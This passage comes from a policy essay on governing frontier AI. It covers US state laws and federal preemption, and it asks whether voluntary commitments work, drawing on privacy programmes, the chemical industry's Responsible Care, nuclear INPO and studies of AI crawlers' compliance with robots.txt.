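Federal action could block the state laws before anyone has tested them. In 2025 Congress considered a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

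An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress has to override the state law, or a court has to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In its proposed policy statement, the FTC argues that federal law already overrides state laws such as Colorado's to the extent that they conflict, because Colorado's law appears to make companies alter their models' answers. That argument seems to apply poorly to SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish documents, follow their own policies and tell the truth about them.

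Some AI companies want a federal law that would replace the states' versions. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override them. Fatima Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a close reading of the proposal published by the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that this could leave a period with no working law, because Congress could cancel the state laws in a day but the federal tests and auditors meant to replace them might take years to build.

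Khan also points out that under OpenAI's plan, a federal body would examine models before release but could not block them, and a company could release its model if the body missed its deadline. A few days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system modelled on aviation, in which the government could stop or reverse a release.

A comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November, with support from both companies, according to Barmann. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged strong AI legislation much more likely as a result, though Trump would still have to sign it. A bill that only cancelled state laws now looks less likely to pass, but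 a compromise could still cancel them in exchange for federal duties.

### Should legislators wait?

There is a reasonable case for waiting to legislate. There are no agreed methods for measuring some of the worst risks, such as a developer losing control of a model, so a detailed law might require the wrong tests and be slow to change. Khan cites cybersecurity as a warning. Congress passed an incident-reporting law in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. Strict rules could also favour the biggest developers, which can most easily afford to comply.

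*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, accepts that acting too early can lock in bad policies, but adds that acting too late can expose people to serious harm. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence while leaving companies some freedom over their methods. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more free-market position, calling mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. One of the Carnegie report's authors now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI, but the institute's agreement makes the conclusion look less self-interested.

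The history of web privacy supports acting early on honesty and reporting. The FTC held back in the late 1990s, and the United States still had no comprehensive privacy law when false P3P policies spread to thousands of sites. Much of the evidence that regulators needed came from academics rather than from waiting. Those academics could test websites freely, which they can't do with an AI company's internal models.

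The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for technical limits than for duties to report incidents, keep records and tell the truth. A legislature can forbid a company from lying about whether it ran a test without knowing how to measure loss of control of an AI system. It could also raise SB 53's penalties and widen the law's definition of an incident without choosing capability thresholds. California has a partial remedy for outdated rules, because its Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers.

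## How far can the web privacy record be applied to AI?

P3P and Do Not Track show how voluntary standards can fail, but not how often they do. In a wider sample, schemes without outside checks and real penalties have also usually achieved little. Some scholars consider the nuclear power industry's scheme a success, but it was backed by a regulator that could shut a plant down. AI companies' web crawlers have a mixed record of obeying robots.txt, a voluntary signal. AI developers also differ from websites in ways that make the privacy record too pessimistic a guide on some points and too optimistic on others.

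### Two failures are not a failure rate

P3P and Do Not Track cannot show how often voluntary standards fail if they were chosen because they failed. Someone looking only for failures could find two such cases whether 10 or 90 out of 100 standards had failed.

The prediction also depends on which voluntary standards we compare AI safety commitments to. Most of W3C's standards are voluntary and work well, but AI safety commitments are more like promises that cost a company money and that outsiders can't easily check.

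The two cases are better evidence about why voluntary standards fail, for example because companies are rewarded for claims that nobody checks, or are asked to honor requests that reduce their revenue. Whether AI companies behave the same way depends on how far they face the same conditions.

### Eight privacy programmes

In *Many Failures*, Gellman and Dixon (2011) reviewed eight leading American privacy programmes from 1997 to about 2007. They wrote it for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group that Dixon runs.

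| Programme | Began | What had happened by 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group, for companies that sold information identifying people | 1997 | Closed in 2001 |
| P3P | 1997 | Still in use, but widely misused |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | No substantive activity reported after 2001 |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 1998 | Took no new applications from 2007, then disappeared |
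| Safe harbour under the children's privacy law | 1998 | Still running, with few participants |
| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | Down to two members by 2003, revived around 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | Lasted about two years |
| US–EU Safe Harbor, for data sent from Europe | 2000 | Still running, though three studies found patchy compliance |

Gellman and Dixon concluded that most of the industry's programmes had failed in at least one important way. They pieced together each programme's history from surviving documents and counted its disappearance as a failure. Counting closures this way could be unfair to a programme that closed because a law had replaced it. The Individual Reference Services Group gave that reason for closing, but according to their review, the law it cited did not cover its member companies.

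This is a better sample than P3P and Do Not Track alone, but it still can't give a reliable failure rate. Gellman and Dixon chose the programmes themselves, did not generally assess the quality of each one, and left out TRUSTe and the Digital Advertising Alliance. Some efforts may also have disappeared without leaving documents. The World Privacy Forum had also taken a side, in a 2007 report that called the Network Advertising Initiative a failure. Gellman and Dixon's comparison of the programmes to a "Potemkin Village" is an accusation about motives, but their dates and membership figures don't depend on it and are easier to check.

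The most useful pattern for AI is that the privacy programmes grew and shrank with regulators' attention. The Network Advertising Initiative stopped its audits as the FTC lost interest, then updated its standards in 2008 when that interest returned. AI companies signed the Accord during intense public pressure, so their conduct in its first few months may be weak evidence of what they will do once the pressure eases.

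The review also complicates the case for outside checks, which can't do much if companies are free to leave. BBBOnline verified its members' practices, handled complaints and had ways to enforce its rules, but companies lost interest and it disappeared.

Government sponsorship was not enough either. Companies certified themselves under the US–EU Safe Harbor, and the Commerce Department, which ran it, never audited them. The children's privacy scheme seemed stronger because its members had to meet standards set by law, and the FTC approved and oversaw the bodies that ran it. Gellman and Dixon suggest that few companies joined because membership did not exempt them from any of the law's requirements.

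### What happened in chemicals

The privacy programmes all came from one country and one period, so other industries make a useful test. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations adopted environmental codes where the public thought an industry was unsafe or untrustworthy, which is how the public now sees AI.

The best-known example is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% over the decade. The association required its roughly 180 member companies to adopt the programme, which covered more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

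In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies. They measured toxic emissions, giving more weight to more harmful chemicals, and adjusted for company size and line of business. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. Between 1990 and 1996 they improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly.

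King and Lenox were cautious about members' slower improvement, because it was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half during the study period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, possibly because the programme drew attention to them. Responsible Care may therefore have had benefits that a comparison with non-members would miss.

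A voluntary code can also hide poor performers, according to the study. If every company adopts the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones, and a careless company can point to its membership after an accident. The Accord could have this effect because all six signatories can now say that they have internal controls and an auditor.

Researchers couldn't easily repeat the study for AI. King and Lenox used emissions figures that American law requires companies to report, and they could compare members with many non-members. No similar public record exists for AI safety, and most of the leading American developers have signed the Accord.

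Responsible Care has since become stricter. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. But the council says it does not independently verify the data members send it, and the 6% figure does not show whether non-members did better or worse.

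### What the nuclear operators had

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to King and Lenox, Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO assessed its members' plants and was backed by a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO twice showed the agency its assessment of a member. In one case, the agency inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

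| | P3P and Do Not Track | INPO | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Thousands of websites and advertising companies | A small group of plant operators | Six AI companies |
| Competition between them | Strong | Weak, because of government regulation | Strong |
| Who assesses them | Nobody, as part of the standard | INPO | An auditor that each company hires |
| Who can stop an unsafe operation | Nobody | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nobody, under the Accord's own terms |

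INPO is the most encouraging precedent for AI, because it shows that companies running a dangerous technology can police each other. But the conditions that helped it are mostly missing from the Accord. Nuclear operators had less reason to worry that a competitor would profit while they fixed a fault, and a member that ignored INPO risked losing its plant. One success is also too little evidence to tell which of these conditions mattered most. King and Lenox tentatively suggest that effective self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who could be regulators, independent certifiers or even the press.

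### Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

The closest test involving AI companies is robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated visitors, known as crawlers, to stay away from some or all of their pages. The format dates from 1994, and crawlers can ignore it. AI companies use crawlers to collect training data, build search indexes and fetch pages while answering a user's question. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a replacement, points out that robots.txt can't distinguish between these uses or verify a crawler's identity.

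In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (2025), Cui, Zha and colleagues collected 582,281 robots.txt files and found that about 7% named at least one AI crawler. They then picked five websites that published live information but had told AI crawlers to stay out. OpenAI and Perplexity had promised that their crawlers ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot would obey robots.txt, but both crawlers obtained live content from such sites. ChatGPT-User also fetched forbidden pages from a server that the researchers ran.

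More recent figures come from TollBit, which sells content licences and crawler-monitoring tools. According to PPC Land (2026), TollBit found that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached forbidden pages. The table lists the findings beside what each operator had promised.

| Crawler | Promise to obey robots.txt | Findings |
|---|---|---|
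| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes, until December 2025 | Fetched forbidden pages in the 2025 tests, and on nearly half of the European sites that named it in 2026 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | Yes | Obtained live content from restricted sites in the 2025 tests |
| YouBot (You.com) | Yes, as of 2025 | Reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in 2026 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | None published | Same result as YouBot |

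TollBit, which produced these figures, profits if publishers worry about crawlers. It counts every visit to a forbidden page as a violation, even if the operator never promised to stay away. Digiday reports a TollBit finding that 30% of all AI scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 reached forbidden pages, but that covers more kinds of crawler than the figures above, so it doesn't show that compliance improved.

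Other research is more favourable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt, and another that attributed some violations to impostors using a known crawler's name. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) studied visits to a university's website and found that crawlers were less likely to obey stricter instructions. One explanation that fits these results is that companies obey when they lose little by it. A training crawler can skip one site among millions, but a chatbot that can't open the page a user asked about gives a worse answer.

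On 9 December 2025, OpenAI dropped its promise that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt. It now says the file may not apply, because the crawler visits a page only when a person asks a question. That is a reasonable argument, since an ordinary browser doesn't consult robots.txt either. Perplexity and Google take the same position on their page fetchers, while Anthropic says all three of its crawlers obey the file. But because of the change, a visit that would have broken OpenAI's promise in November 2025 would not have broken it in January 2026. AI companies have rewritten their safety frameworks with the same effect.

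Some websites now have a stronger defence because Cloudflare, which protects and delivers more than 20% of web domains, can block crawlers itself. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked training crawlers and page fetchers by default from pages with advertisements on domains that newly join its network. It also withdraws trusted status from crawlers it catches abusing a site's stated preferences. Cloudflare can therefore respond to what a crawler does, whereas Internet Explorer relied on a website's claims about itself. AI safety promises have no equivalent enforcement, because no outsider controls a developer's access to its own unreleased models.

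### A new signal for AI training

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been trying since about the start of 2025 to agree on a better way for websites to state their preferences about AI. Its working group has repeated some of Do Not Track's history. The European think tank Open Future (2026) reports that the two sides proved "irreconcilable" in a dispute over AI uses other than training. A formal call for consensus failed, and by March 2026 the group's chairs were cutting contentious terms, according to the IETF. The group does not plan to create any means of enforcement.

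The August draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) warns that its contents do not reflect consensus. The group drafting it has nearly settled what "AI training" means and has mostly agreed on "search", but it is still arguing about what happens when a model uses a page to answer a question.

Like companies, the Electronic Frontier Foundation has objections. Writing for the foundation, Noble (2026) argued in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access also supports useful tools for finding, preserving and studying information. The foundation had wanted a strict version of Do Not Track, so its opposition here illustrates that a signal can be too restrictive as well as too weak.

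On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed a simpler signal in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It would let a site refuse all AI training with a few lines in robots.txt. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have all committed to support it by 2027. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks their support might make it the standard in practice.

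That is faster agreement than Do Not Track ever achieved, and the companies have another reason to keep their word. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which include most of the largest American and European developers, commit to obey machine-readable preferences. Cooper also explains that drafting the code helped prompt the IETF's work.

However, the new signal leaves out the uses that now matter most. Cooper notes that it has no equivalent setting for search, and that the industry's attention has moved from training models to using them. *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) reports that the companies are handling the signal differently. At Google, the signal will also cover "grounding", in which the Gemini model draws on web pages to support its answers, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back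 one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). A site owner who writes the same few lines for all the companies will therefore get different results from them.

### How AI developers differ from websites

The small number of leading AI developers is a point in favour of their commitments. Gellman and Dixon found it hard to work out what share of companies had joined a privacy programme, because nobody knew how many companies there were. The main AI developers are easy to list, and anyone can see which commitments each has signed. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups cooperate more easily, because one or two members may value the shared benefit enough to contribute more than their share. But a small group can still compete fiercely, and if one of six developers neglects safety, the other five will face much more competitive pressure than a website would from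 one dishonest site among millions.

AI safety commitments mostly protect the general public, whereas P3P and Do Not Track protected a website's own visitors. This probably makes AI promises harder to keep. A visitor who disliked a site's privacy practices could go elsewhere, but someone harmed by a cyberattack may never have used the model behind it, so they can't put pressure on its developer by leaving. However, a hacked company or a breached government portal attracts far more attention than a misused cookie, which gives AI companies a strong reason to be careful after an incident and a weaker one beforehand.

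Some safety work also improves the product, whereas honouring Do Not Track brought an advertising company almost nothing. An AI model that follows instructions and reports its work honestly is both safer and easier to sell. But few customers will notice better protection against biological weapons, and hardly any will welcome a company's decision to withhold a more capable model. Predictions from the privacy record are therefore probably too pessimistic for promises to make models reliable, and more accurate for promises that mainly bring expense or delay.

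Staff who are willing to speak out also make AI commitments stronger, whereas P3P seems to have had no such check from inside companies. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have weakened that check, whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

The speed of AI progress weakens voluntary commitments. Gellman and Dixon warned in 2011 that the web was changing so fast that privacy rules might not make sense a year or two later. AI is changing faster still. A company can update its framework more quickly than a legislature can amend a law, which is a strength of voluntary rules, but it can also use an update to drop a promise that has become inconvenient. Speed also leaves less time to correct mistakes. On the web, thirteen years passed between the first Do Not Track add-on and California's first settlement over Global Privacy Control.

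Some harm from AI might also be irreversible, which raises the level of compliance needed. Suppose the leading developers release 20 models in a year, and each release independently has a 95% chance of following the promised safety procedure. The chance that all 20 follow it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A 95% compliance rate would be excellent for a browser privacy signal, because the remaining 5% of sites would do limited damage and regulators could pursue them later. Most lapses in AI safety would also do little damage, but the worst could cause permanent harm. AI companies could therefore keep their promises much more often than websites did and still expose the public to serious risk.

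### Do voluntary standards prepare the way for law or delay it?

A voluntary standard can fail and still be useful if legislators later adopt its ideas. Do Not Track arguably led to Global Privacy Control, which kept the idea of a one-line browser message and gained a legal meaning. P3P had a smaller success of this kind. In 2002, Congress required federal agencies to publish machine-readable privacy policies, and P3P was the only format that met the requirement, according to Gellman and Dixon. AI safety frameworks may be the best example so far. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in 2023, and California now requires the largest developers to have one.

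Wildeford argues that starting with voluntary commitments shows legislators what works. It also weakens a common complaint about new laws, because a company finds it harder to call a duty impossible if it has already promised to do the same thing.

The main objection is that legislators can take a voluntary standard as a reason not to act. Some privacy groups opposed P3P from the beginning for this reason. Gellman and Dixon argue that the weak programmes of the period were good enough "to fend off regulators" until the political mood changed. The FTC told Congress in 2000 that self-regulation had fallen well short, but in 2010 its staff again suggested that robust, enforceable self-regulation might provide a Do Not Track mechanism without legislation.

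It is difficult to prove that the voluntary standards delayed legislation. Congress often fails to pass laws even when no voluntary alternative exists, and it did pass a children's privacy law in 1998, when the privacy programmes were just starting. P3P and similar efforts seem to have given opponents of regulation a useful argument, but may not have changed the outcome.

The delay between voluntary promises and law has been shorter for AI so far, at least in the states. California's AI safety law took effect about two and a half years after the first White House promises, while its consumer privacy law came 16 years after W3C finished P3P. Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive law on either subject, and the Accord could still become an argument for waiting.

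Legislators who borrow from a voluntary standard can also inherit its weaknesses. California's privacy law avoided this by writing its own definitions of selling and sharing data instead of relying on the disputed word "track". The state's AI safety law adopted the idea of a safety framework but let each developer set its own thresholds, even though these were the part of the voluntary system that most needed to be set by someone other than the developer.
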